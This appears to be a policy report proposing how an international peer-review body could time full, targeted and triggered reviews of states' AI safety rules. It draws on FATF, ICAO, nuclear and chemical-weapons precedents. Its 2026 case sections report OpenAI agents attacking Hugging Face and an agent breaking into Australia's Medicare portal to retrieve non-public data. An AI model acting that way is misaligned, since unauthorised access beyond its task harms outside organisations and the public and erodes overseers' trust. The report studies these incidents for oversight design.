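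For six core Recommendations, including those on the crime of money laundering and the reporting of suspicious transactions, the Plenary can require a new rating if a country's compliance has fallen to partial or none. For the others, it can only ask the country to deal with the new gaps during follow-up. If effectiveness has fallen, the country may have to write an overview to help the Plenary decide whether an expert should look more closely. Experts who re-rate a Recommendation examine all of it, including parts that have not changed, so they can find weaknesses that nobody had raised.

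The clause sets no deadline. The Plenary meets three times a year, so a decision comes about two months, on average, after a decline comes to light, and experts start work only after that.

ICAO can declare a significant safety concern without a vote of its members. It does so when a state lets a company keep using a licence or approval even though the company doesn't meet minimum standards, which puts aviation at immediate risk. It can declare one during an audit, a validation mission or a mandatory information request. It then sends the technical details to every member state so that other governments can take precautions. It also has a public page for the states concerned.

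ICAO's information request is the most useful part for AI because it doesn't require a visit. A government can't end the inquiry by ignoring the request, because ICAO can record a missed deadline or an incomplete answer as a finding, or as a significant safety concern where the facts justify one.

Thailand's case shows the value of telling governments before the public. ICAO audited the country in January 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines in March, and ICAO flagged the country publicly in June. The flag stayed until October 2017. According to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*, its Council approved a similar mechanism for aviation security in February 2010 to deal with urgent problems outside the established process.

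### Reviews that governments improvised after Fukushima

Europe had no standing trigger for a nuclear accident abroad. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan, EU leaders asked for "stress tests" of the Union's nuclear plants, and officials had to design the review from scratch:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2011 | The accident begins |
| 25 March 2011 | EU leaders ask for the tests |
| Late May 2011 | Regulators and the European Commission agree on what to examine |
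| 31 October 2011 | Plant operators submit their final reports |
| 31 December 2011 | National regulators submit theirs |
| January–April 2012 | Experts from other countries review the reports and visit |
| Late April 2012 | European regulators approve the peer review report |
| October 2012 | The Commission publishes its conclusions |

At 13 months, the stress tests were hardly faster than the FATF, which takes 15 months to evaluate a single country, but they produced findings on 17 countries at once. The peer review itself took only about four months. Governments spent two months agreeing on questions that a body with a standing trigger could have written in advance.

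Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty under which countries review one another's reports every three years, held their regular meeting in April 2011, the month after the Fukushima accident. They agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting on the accident, which took place from 27 to 31 August 2012. The treaty also allows any member to request a meeting, which is held within six months if a majority agrees. The members chose to wait longer, which was reasonable up to a point because nobody yet knew the full state of the damaged reactors and governments needed time to study their own. An AI review body could require a short report on the known facts within weeks and a later one on the causes.

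The scope of a triggered review matters as much as its speed. The stress tests concentrated on earthquakes, floods, loss of power and cooling, and the management of severe accidents, but the Japanese parliament's inquiry put much of the blame on regulators who were too close to the industry. The extraordinary meeting included national organisations among its six topics. After an AI incident, reviewers who looked only at the developer's technical mistake could similarly miss a regulator's failure to ask about it.

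### Why states seldom accuse one another

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, though it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. The final report is due 30 days after the inspection ends.

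The challenge inspection has the strictest deadlines of any trigger in the table, but no state appears to have used it as of December 2026, and governments have preferred other routes. Ukraine asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections, to investigate alleged Russian use of chemical weapons, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* does not describe this as a request for a challenge inspection.

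In Syria, the OPCW has worked with the consent of the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's. OPCW (2026) reported a January visit to a Syrian military base, which the two sides had postponed from 2025 because the site was unsafe. By May, teams had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions with the authorities' support, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). While Assad was in power, other members doubted Syria's declaration of its stockpile for a decade, but none demanded a challenge inspection.

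A member that demands an inspection bears most of the burden, while a successful inspection benefits every member, including those that stayed quiet. The accuser damages its relations with the accused, may have to reveal how it got its information, and is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused can demand an inspection in return, and the Council can consider making the accuser pay if it abused the right to demand one. The longer nobody uses the procedure, the more hostile the first request will seem.

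An unused procedure might still deter cheating, since a government can't rule out its use. But the Syrian case suggests that even strong and lasting suspicion may not be enough to trigger it, and a government that has noticed this has less reason to fear the procedure.

States would have similar reasons to avoid accusing one another over AI. Australia had clear grounds to complain in September 2026, after an American company's AI agent broke into a government website. But *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Australian government was also keen to attract investment from American AI companies. A trigger for AI reviews is more likely to be used if a secretariat can open the review itself, on evidence from any government, company or researcher.

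### Four candidate triggers for AI

Four kinds of event could justify reviewing a country early, and each would lead reviewers to a different question:

| Event | What reviewers would ask | Likely source of information |
|---|---|---|
| A developer declares that a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold | Did a regulator see the results, and could it have acted before release? | The developer |
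| A serious AI incident crosses a border | Did the developer have to report it, and did the report reach the right authority? | The developer or the victim |
| A state gains its first frontier developer | Do its laws reach that developer, and can its regulator supervise it? | The government, chip exporters or the developer |
| A state repeals or suspends a rule | Which duties have gone, and does anything replace them? | Official legal texts |

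A legal change is the easiest of these events to detect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments to the EU's AI Act postponed duties on high-risk uses of AI. A trigger covering any suspended rule would have opened a review when the amendments took effect on 27 July, and reviewers could have started reading eight months earlier, when the Commission proposed them. A trigger limited to frontier developers' duties would not have opened one. Where a country's law relies on a company's own safety framework, weakening that framework should also open a review.

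The arrival of a first frontier developer is harder to date, because a company may plan a data centre, start a large training run and release a model over several years. If the release triggers the review, the review will come too late to influence how the state supervises the training. A better trigger would be a company in the state announcing a training run above a set amount of computation. None of the 2026 cases below would have met this condition for a first developer, since they all involved OpenAI, which is based in a country that already had several frontier developers.

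### The 2026 cases

| Case | Would a trigger have fired? | Earliest date | Whose information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity | Yes, on the declaration | 1 September, or 7 August if a warning counts | OpenAI's |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Doubtful, if the incident has to cross a border | 16 July for the attack, 20 July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face's, then OpenAI's |
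| An OpenAI agent enters the Australian Medicare portal | Yes for unauthorised access, no if the rule requires major harm | 10 September | OpenAI's |

Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August it could not rule out GPT-6 Astra reaching Critical, its highest level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. Reviewers would have had 27 days before the release if the August warning had triggered a review, but only two if the trigger had required a firm declaration.

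Even 27 days would be short for a review of a country's rules, so the triggered review could not serve as a check on the release. Other governments could still learn from it, within a month or two, whether any American authority had seen the test results and had the power to delay the model. Governments that want a say before release would need to give their regulators that power in national law.

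OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). This was among the most serious AI incidents of the year, yet a cross-border trigger might have missed it because both companies are American. Customers or servers abroad might have brought it within the rule, but a legal dispute over that could have lasted longer than a review should. A better trigger would cover any serious attack on an outside organisation, wherever it is based.

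This case moved much faster than the Australian one because the victim itself detected the incident. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August, less than six weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. They investigated agents and a company, whereas reviewers of a country would also have had to examine the authorities. Still, the speed suggests a review body could get a reliable account of the facts within about six weeks if the developer cooperates.

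**The Medicare portal.** An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The dates come mainly from government emails and messages released on 23 November, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since access |
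|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
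| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |
| 10 November | The government releases the recommendations of a review | 144 |

The date of access was 18 June in the United States, where OpenAI's staff work. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI found the breach while searching old records after the Hugging Face attack, and that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. No triggered review could therefore have opened before August, and without a duty to report, none would have opened before 10 September.

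A reporting duty would have shortened only part of the delay, because it would not have affected the 54 days or so before OpenAI noticed the breach. If the 72-hour limit in New York's RAISE Act had applied from 12 August, the report would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day limit would have brought it forward by two weeks. However, the breach might not have met the definition of an incident in either state, and New York's law was not yet in force.

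The severity threshold would have mattered more than the deadline. Ministers described the breach's impact as minor, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia first rated the breach as low impact, and a briefing for its minister on 18 September said it had no regulatory implications. Less than two months later, the government accepted 18 recommendations in response to the breach. A trigger that relied on the victim's first estimate of the damage would have missed this breach, which exposed serious gaps in the rules. It would be safer to define the trigger by what the AI system did, such as gaining access without permission to a system outside the developer's control.

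A trigger that depended on a formal complaint would also have failed. The Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* on the aggregator HeadTopics.

### Australia's own triggered review

Australia held a quick review after the breach, and the government released the recommendations 47 days after announcing the incident. The title of the *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, indicates that the review covered the government's own arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident. Those arrangements needed attention, since OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the company reported it.

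The review had two weaknesses that foreign reviewers could have avoided. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Services Australia helped carry out the review although its own website had been at fault, and that the government published the recommendations but not the findings. Australia also had no authority to examine American rules. Peer reviewers could have asked whether any American law required OpenAI to warn a foreign government, and whether an American regulator knew about the breach before Australia did.

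The recommendations could eventually provide better information for such a trigger. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a system's developers or users did not intend. The published review created no reporting rule or start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted, although some reports presented the recommendation as a firm new duty. The government is also considering duties to allow independent evaluation of models and to publish safety frameworks, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites The Guardian. The government may introduce legislation in 2027.

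### When companies set the threshold

A review triggered by a developer's declaration depends on the company's judgment of its own model, and OpenAI's Critical level need not match another company's highest level. If a declaration brings foreign reviewers to the company's home country, the company and its government may both prefer that the company find the evidence inconclusive.

A company can also benefit from declaring that a model is dangerously capable. Customers and investors learn that the model is powerful, and an early warning shows regulators that the company is careful. OpenAI has rated some models High as a precaution, without waiting for proof. Its record does not show how it would behave if a declaration led to a review of American rules and possibly to trade measures.

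OpenAI's declarations alone would have triggered a review at least three times in 2026, in February and September for cybersecurity and in November for AI self-improvement. A separate team for each declaration would have asked the same American authorities much the same questions three times in nine months. The review body could instead keep one file open for the country and add questions about each new danger.

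To rely less on the company's judgment, the body could also let a government AI institute trigger a review when its own tests find a comparable ability. A change in the company's threshold should also trigger a review, because a company could otherwise avoid one by raising the threshold shortly before a model reached it.

### The incentive to stay quiet

Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Any company could give that reason, and sometimes it would be true. The reporting deadline should run from when the company first suspects an incident, and the company should be allowed to correct its report later. OpenAI now says it will notify those affected even when it has only partial information.

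Better monitoring can lead to much faster alerts. OpenAI told the hearing that it now watches its training models in real time, and that this let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That compares with 83 days for the Medicare breach. The 48-hour figure is OpenAI's own, from a week when the company was under intense public pressure.

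Searching for old incidents is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, and it is checking tests back to November 2025. Anthropic reported that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites, but a company that never searched could also report finding nothing. If every report leads to a review, the countries with the most diligent developers will face the most reviews, so reviewers should ask how thoroughly a developer searched as well as how many incidents it found.

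Governments may also want to keep an incident quiet. While Services Australia was still investigating, its chief information security officer wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. He may have had a good reason, since publicity can attract attackers before a weakness is fixed. But a victim state that controls the timing of disclosure can, for its own convenience, delay a review that disclosure would trigger. The state could instead immediately notify the review body in confidence, and the body could set a publication date.

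Protection from penalties would give companies a reason to report incidents early. HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to offer some protection to companies that report on time. The same principle should apply to countries. An incident should lead reviewers to ask questions, but it should not by itself lower the country's rating. Otherwise, a government would have a reason to discourage its developers from reporting.

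### False alarms

A trigger broad enough to catch the Medicare breach would also catch many smaller events. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. A review body that opened a full review for each incident would have no time for anything else, and governments would soon stop taking the reviews seriously.

The body can reduce the work by checking each alert briefly and reviewing only those that may reveal a weakness in a country's rules. If it receives *N* alerts a year, a brief check takes *a* person-weeks, a review takes *b*, and a share *p* of the alerts leads to a review, the total is

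*N* × (*a* + *p* × *b*)

If a check takes two person-weeks, a review takes 32, and one alert in ten leads to a review, 100 alerts would take 520 person-weeks. That is about 12 full-time staff at 45 working weeks a year. Reviewing all 100 without a check would take 3,200 person-weeks, or about 71 staff. The inputs are guesses, apart from the rough number of alerts, but the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact values. Grouping incidents with the same cause would reduce the work further, because many of OpenAI's notifications probably came from the same kind of failure.

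The brief check also limits the harm from a false alert. The reviewers would ask the government for a few documents by a fixed date and, if the answers were satisfactory, close the matter without a visit or public criticism. They should still publish the number of alerts and the reasons for closing them, after removing sensitive details, so that outsiders could see whether the body was dismissing cases that involved powerful countries.

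## Building a review timetable for national AI safety obligations

Suppose 40 states, about as many as belong to the FATF, agree on a standard for frontier AI safety and set up a body through which they review one another. Four of them host frontier developers, eight more have computing clusters large enough for a major training run, and 28 have neither. Their standard contains all three kinds of obligation: those covering institutions and powers, those covering procedures, and those covering numbers, definitions and test lists, which go out of date fastest.

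A single interval would be a poor fit. A regulator's legal powers in a state without developers can wait six years for a full review, but the test list in a state whose developers release new models every few months can't. The body could divide the work like this:

| Obligation | 4 states with frontier developers | 8 states with large clusters | 28 other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and powers | Full review every six years, staff figures every quarter | Same | Same |
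| Procedures | Yearly targeted review, triggered review after a serious incident | Yearly targeted review, triggered review after a serious incident | Quarterly form, triggered review after a serious incident |
| Numbers, definitions and test lists | Yearly targeted review, trigger when a model reaches a danger threshold | Yearly targeted review, trigger when a company announces a very large training run | Monthly check of legal texts, trigger when a large data centre opens |

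The IMF sorts countries in a similar way for its Financial Sector Assessment Program, which examines how well a country's banks and regulators would cope with a crisis. Countries whose financial sectors matter most to others must take part. The IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP* gives the number of such jurisdictions as 25 in 2010, 29 in 2013 and 47 after a review in 2021. The 33 most important must take part every five years. An AI list would probably grow too, as more states build data centres. According to a statement to the IMF Board, the 2021 extension required only 1.5 extra full-time staff a year, so a longer list need not require many more staff if the added states are reviewed infrequently or briefly.

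### Staff and cost of a review

The FATF doesn't appear to publish how many hours its assessors work. If each assessor spends three weeks on the visit, five on the first full draft and six on reading, revision and meetings, that is 14 weeks per person. A team of five or six, plus three outside reviewers at a week each, would need 73 to 87 assessor-weeks, or about 80.

The best published costs are for the IMF's financial assessments. In the early 2010s the IMF carried out 14 to 16 a year for $13–15 million, or roughly $0.9 million each. IMF (2021) gives a more recent rate of 12 to 14 a year for about 3% of direct spending. The IMF's *FY2021—Output Cost Estimates and Budget Outturn* (2021) reports net spending of $1.126 billion, 39% of it on internal support, governance and the IMF's own finances. If "direct spending" means the other 61%, which is a guess about the IMF's accounting, each assessment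 cost about $1.6 million. These assessments include modelling of how banks would fare in a crisis, which an AI review wouldn't need, but an AI review would need specialists in frontier models, who are also expensive.

The FATF's budget for 2024 was 14.3 million, presumably in euros, and almost three-quarters of it went on staff. FATF (2025) counts 68 people in the secretariat, 51 of them in policy work. The staff also maintain the standard and the public lists, so the budget covers much more than evaluations. But it omits much of the cost of the assessors, whom governments lend.

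An AI body that relied on governments to supply assessors, as the FATF does, would demand a lot of those governments. Under a 2022 draft of the FATF procedures, the largest members were expected to supply assessors at least nine times in a six-year round, although members had not yet agreed on the numbers. If the FATF evaluated every member every year, the same countries would have to supply assessors at least nine times a year.

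Reviews on much smaller budgets have struggled. According to United Nations (2013), the regular budget paid about $1.47 million for nine posts for the corruption convention's reviews in 2010–2011. With 47 or 48 new reviews planned each year, there were more than five for each post, which left little capacity to follow up with late governments. The organised-crime convention's reviews depend on voluntary money, of which only about $640,000 a year is recurrent (UNODC (2024)). An AI body that has to publish every quarter would need a more dependable budget.

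### Four timetables compared

The comparison below uses these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| States | 40, of which 12 have developers or large clusters | Total close to the FATF's membership, split assumed |
| Full review: work | 80 assessor-weeks | Team size published, hours assumed |
| Full review: age at publication | 8 months for the facts, 17 for the standard | Calculated from the FATF's timetable |
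| Targeted review: work | Two reviewers for four weeks per state | Assumed |
| Targeted review: age at publication | 2 months for the facts, 5 for the question asked | Assumed |
| Quarterly form: work | Half an assessor-week per state each quarter | Assumed |
| Quarterly form: publication | One month after the deadline | Assumed |
| Triggers: work | 20 alerts a year at two assessor-weeks each, two of which lead to reviews of 32 assessor-weeks | Assumed |
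| Triggers: publication | Six weeks after the alert | Assumed |

The number of alerts is low because the body would group incidents with the same cause. The mean detection delay is the age at publication plus half the interval, as in the FATF calculation. For full reviews, this figure is optimistic when a threshold is outdated, because it assumes that governments amend the standard on the day the threshold stops working. The calculations exclude follow-up reports and assume that 80 assessor-weeks cost $0.9 million to $1.6 million.

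| Timetable | Mean delay, repealed duty | Mean delay, outdated threshold | Reports a year | Assessor-weeks a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF-like: full review every six years | 44 months | 53 months | 7 full | 533 | $6–11 million |
| Yearly for all: full review every year | 14 months | 23 months | 40 full | 3,200 | $36–64 million |
| Tiered: six-year full reviews, yearly targeted reviews, quarterly forms | 2.5 months | 11 months in the 12 listed states, 53 in the others | 7 full, 12 short | 709 | $8–14 million |
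| Tiered with triggers | About 2 months | 4.5 months if an AI institute tests the model, otherwise as above | 7 full, 12 short, 2 triggered | 813 | $9–16 million |

The 4.5 months give an institute three months to test a new model and the review body six weeks to publish a note. The three-month figure is also an assumption.

Yearly full reviews take six times the work of the FATF-like timetable and would still detect a repealed law much later than a quarterly form would. Assuming 45 working weeks a year, the tiered timetable requires about four more full-time people than the FATF-like one, and adding triggers requires two or three more. Most of the improvement comes from these small additions because reviewers can check a legal text without repeating the whole evaluation.

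The ranking doesn't depend much on the guess that a full review takes 80 assessor-weeks. If it took only 40, the tiered timetable with triggers would still need about a third of the work of reviewing everyone every year. The number of alerts matters more. A hundred ungrouped alerts would raise the total from 813 to about 1,230 assessor-weeks, and at around 480 alerts the timetable would take as much work as yearly reviews for everyone.

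The comparison is unfair to annual reviews in one respect, because it assumes they would follow the FATF's slow procedure. Fifty permanent staff working as the IMF does might review all 40 states every year and publish within two months, for a mean delay of eight months. This would take 2,250 assessor-weeks, nearly three times as many as the tiered timetable with triggers. If a regulator in one of the 28 other states stopped doing its job, the staff would notice within eight months on average. Under the tiered timetable this could take 44 months, because a form can't show it reliably. Governments that consider those states a serious risk may find the extra staff worth paying for.

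If assessors applied the standard as it stood at the end of the visit, the delay for an outdated threshold would fall by nine months in both timetables that rely on full reviews. This change would require no extra staff.

### Two changes under each timetable

An average is a poor guide to a particular case. Suppose one of the eight cluster states is under full review. Assessors stop collecting facts on 1 January 2028, and the body publishes the report on 1 September. On 1 March, the state repeals its incident-reporting duty. On 1 June, a local developer releases a model that hacks as well as models above the state's training threshold, though it was trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that threshold.

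*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates how the second change could happen. A capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The paper compares the threshold rules in the EU, the United States and the UK and finds that none covers this extra computation.

| Timetable | First finding on the repeal | First finding on the threshold |
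|---|---|---|
| FATF-like | September 2034, after 78 months | September 2034, after 75 months |
| Yearly for all | September 2029, after 18 months | September 2030, after 27 months |
| Tiered | End of April 2028, after 2 months | March 2029, after 9 months |
| Tiered with triggers | End of April 2028, after 2 months | Mid-October 2028, after 4.5 months |

Under the FATF-like timetable, reviewers credit the state in the September 2028 report with a duty it repealed six months earlier, and the mistake stands for another six years. With yearly reviews, readers learn of the repeal in the next report. Under the tiered timetable, the state must answer the quarterly form by 31 March, reviewers check the answer against the official legal text, and the body publishes the change a month later. When the full report comes out in September, the body should print the newer entry at the front, or many readers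 will see only the old finding.

Triggers don't speed this up, because a brief check that began on 1 April would end in mid-May, after the quarterly results. The form shows that the duty has gone, but in a triggered review, reviewers can also ask whether developers still report voluntarily and which authority would now learn of an incident.

Full reviews handle changes to the threshold worse because the standard they apply is fixed early. Even if governments changed the threshold on 1 June 2028, a yearly report published in September 2029 would apply the April 2028 text and rate the state compliant. The 2030 report would be the first to apply the new rule.

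A targeted review doesn't have to wait for the standard. If the body chooses its question each October and publishes its targeted reviews the following March, it could ask which authority can extend the rules to a model below the threshold, and when that authority last considered doing so. The state would have to answer these questions about this particular model nine months after its release. In one of the 28 other states, the same model might go without a finding until 2034, unless someone triggers a review.

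The fastest result depends on an AI institute testing the model and reporting what it finds to the review body. If no institute has access to the model, or if the institute that tests it keeps the result secret, the timetable with triggers is no faster than the one without. A finding also doesn't protect anyone until the state acts on it, which takes much longer if the state has to pass a new law first.

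### How the timetable could fail

The quarterly form takes the least staff time of any part of the design and is the easiest to neglect. Half a week per state gives reviewers about 40 minutes for each of 30 questions. If the body doubled the number of questions without hiring anyone, reviewers would have 20 minutes for each and might start copying answers into the database unread. The FATF's crypto survey shows how far governments' answers can differ from assessors' ratings. It would be a warning sign if reviewers corrected almost nothing on the forms while full reviews kept finding errors in them. The body should therefore publish each quarter how many answers it checked and how many it changed.

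Some questions also need a face-to-face conversation. When the pandemic stopped travel, the IMF held its financial assessments remotely, and 62% of the staff who answered a survey found this less effective than a visit. The main reasons, according to the IMF's *2021 FSAP Review* (2021), were the difficulty of building rapport and discussing sensitive matters. An official is more likely to admit in person than on a form that nobody reads the incident reports.

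Short reviews may also crowd out full ones, as happened in the IMF's work on money laundering. The IMF's *Press Release No. 14/167* (2014) reports that most of its directors agreed to reduce full assessments to two or three a year, partly because staff were covering the subject more in other work. The IMF's *2018 Review of the Fund's AML/CFT Strategy* (2018) gives the minimum as one or two. By 2023 IMF staff were delivering one a year. Each reduction may have been sensible, since staff also helped to check other bodies' reports, but together they left the IMF with few full assessments of its own.

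Emergencies can also delay reviews. In 2020 the IMF paused its yearly consultations and financial assessments for six months to deal with the pandemic. Over the financial year, staff spent 27% more hours on lending than the average for the previous three years, and 14% fewer on monitoring individual countries. A serious AI incident could likewise take reviewers away from scheduled work for months. If the AI body dropped two of its roughly seven full reviews a year, a round would take more than eight and a half years. If the body published the date of each state's last full review and the number overdue, readers could see the delays.

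A narrower review can reasonably replace a full one in some cases. The IMF assessed Singapore's whole financial system in 2013 and found its regulation among the best in the world. The next assessment, in 2019, could concentrate on two themes because risks had not materially increased and the rules had not weakened. A state with a good first AI review and no frontier developer might qualify for a narrower review. The four states with frontier developers rarely would, because each new model can raise the risk. Narrower reviews also make it harder to compare countries, and 60% of the officials in the IMF's survey counted its standardised assessments among the most useful parts of the programme.

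Triggers could go unused, as challenge inspections have under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A year without alerts might mean that nothing happened or that incidents went unreported, so the body should compare its files with incidents in the press, companies' own reports and AI institutes' tests. If three known break-ins led to no alert, either the trigger is defined too narrowly or the people who knew about them didn't report them.

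The last danger is that findings arrive faster than governments can act. A state that needs two years to pass a law could see the same gap reported in eight quarterly updates. Officials would learn to ignore the updates, and journalists might mistake a repeated finding for a new failure. The body should list each gap once, with its deadline, and add to the entry only when something changes. If most of an update repeats old findings, the body should ask fewer questions.

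### Testing the developers directly

Some people would say peer review is the wrong instrument. Even on the fastest of these timetables, reviewers report weeks after an event, and they assess a government when the danger lies in a model. On this view, AI institutes should test models before release, regulators should use their own powers to demand information, and independent evaluators should work inside the companies, where they can see a model long before the public does.

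Governments had made some progress on testing by mid-2026. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions, including the EU, India and Singapore, with an AI safety institute or a similar body that tests models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to test frontier models.

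Regulators' binding powers were newer, and the European Commission had begun using its own only in August. Among evaluators inside companies, METR investigated AI's contribution to research at Anthropic and found things that a foreign delegation would not have discovered by reading laws. Because of the redactions, though, other governments had to rely partly on METR's word.

The objection is right about speed. In the example of the outdated threshold, the institute's test shortens the delay from nine months to 4.5. A government that can afford only one should set up a testing institute rather than pay for more frequent reviews of other states.

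Direct testing also has problems. A developer can leave a voluntary agreement, perhaps just when its models become most dangerous. The *Five-step roadmap* notes that test results often fail to predict how a model performs in real use. Technical controls on how companies run their models are limited too. Ansari examined 20 and found that the commercial technology needed for 15 was already in use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

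That last result is the best argument for keeping some review of states. If a government runs a dangerous model or protects the company that does, its own institute is unlikely to expose it, so other governments would have to ask about it. Ho and colleagues expected monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult, although they thought these powers might share an interest in safe AI.

Someone also has to check that each state's institute does what its government claims. Eleven jurisdictions with an institute leave many without one, and an institute may exist without testing the models that matter. A yearly targeted review could ask each of the 12 listed states:

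- which frontier models from local developers its authorities tested before release;
- how many days of access the testers had, and to which version of the model;
- whether anyone could have delayed the release, and under which law;
- what the authority did after its most worrying result.

Most of the answers would be dates, numbers or legal texts, so reviewers could verify many of them without rerunning the tests. Reviewers would still need confidential access to judge the most worrying result. Governments without an institute would benefit most, because they depend on tests that others run.

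This case for reviews is much weaker if the states where the developers are based refuse to take part. A review body without them might still be useful to the cluster states, but it couldn't determine whether the most capable models had been seriously tested.

Reviews also compete with testing for experts. The tiered timetable with triggers needs about 18 full-time people, half as many as the European Commission had in its AI evaluation unit when its powers began. Most of them don't need to be frontier model specialists, since lawyers and former regulators can read statutes, check staff figures and interview officials. The targeted reviews, alert checks and triggered reviews need more technical knowledge, but together they take only 200 assessor-weeks a year, the work of four or five people.
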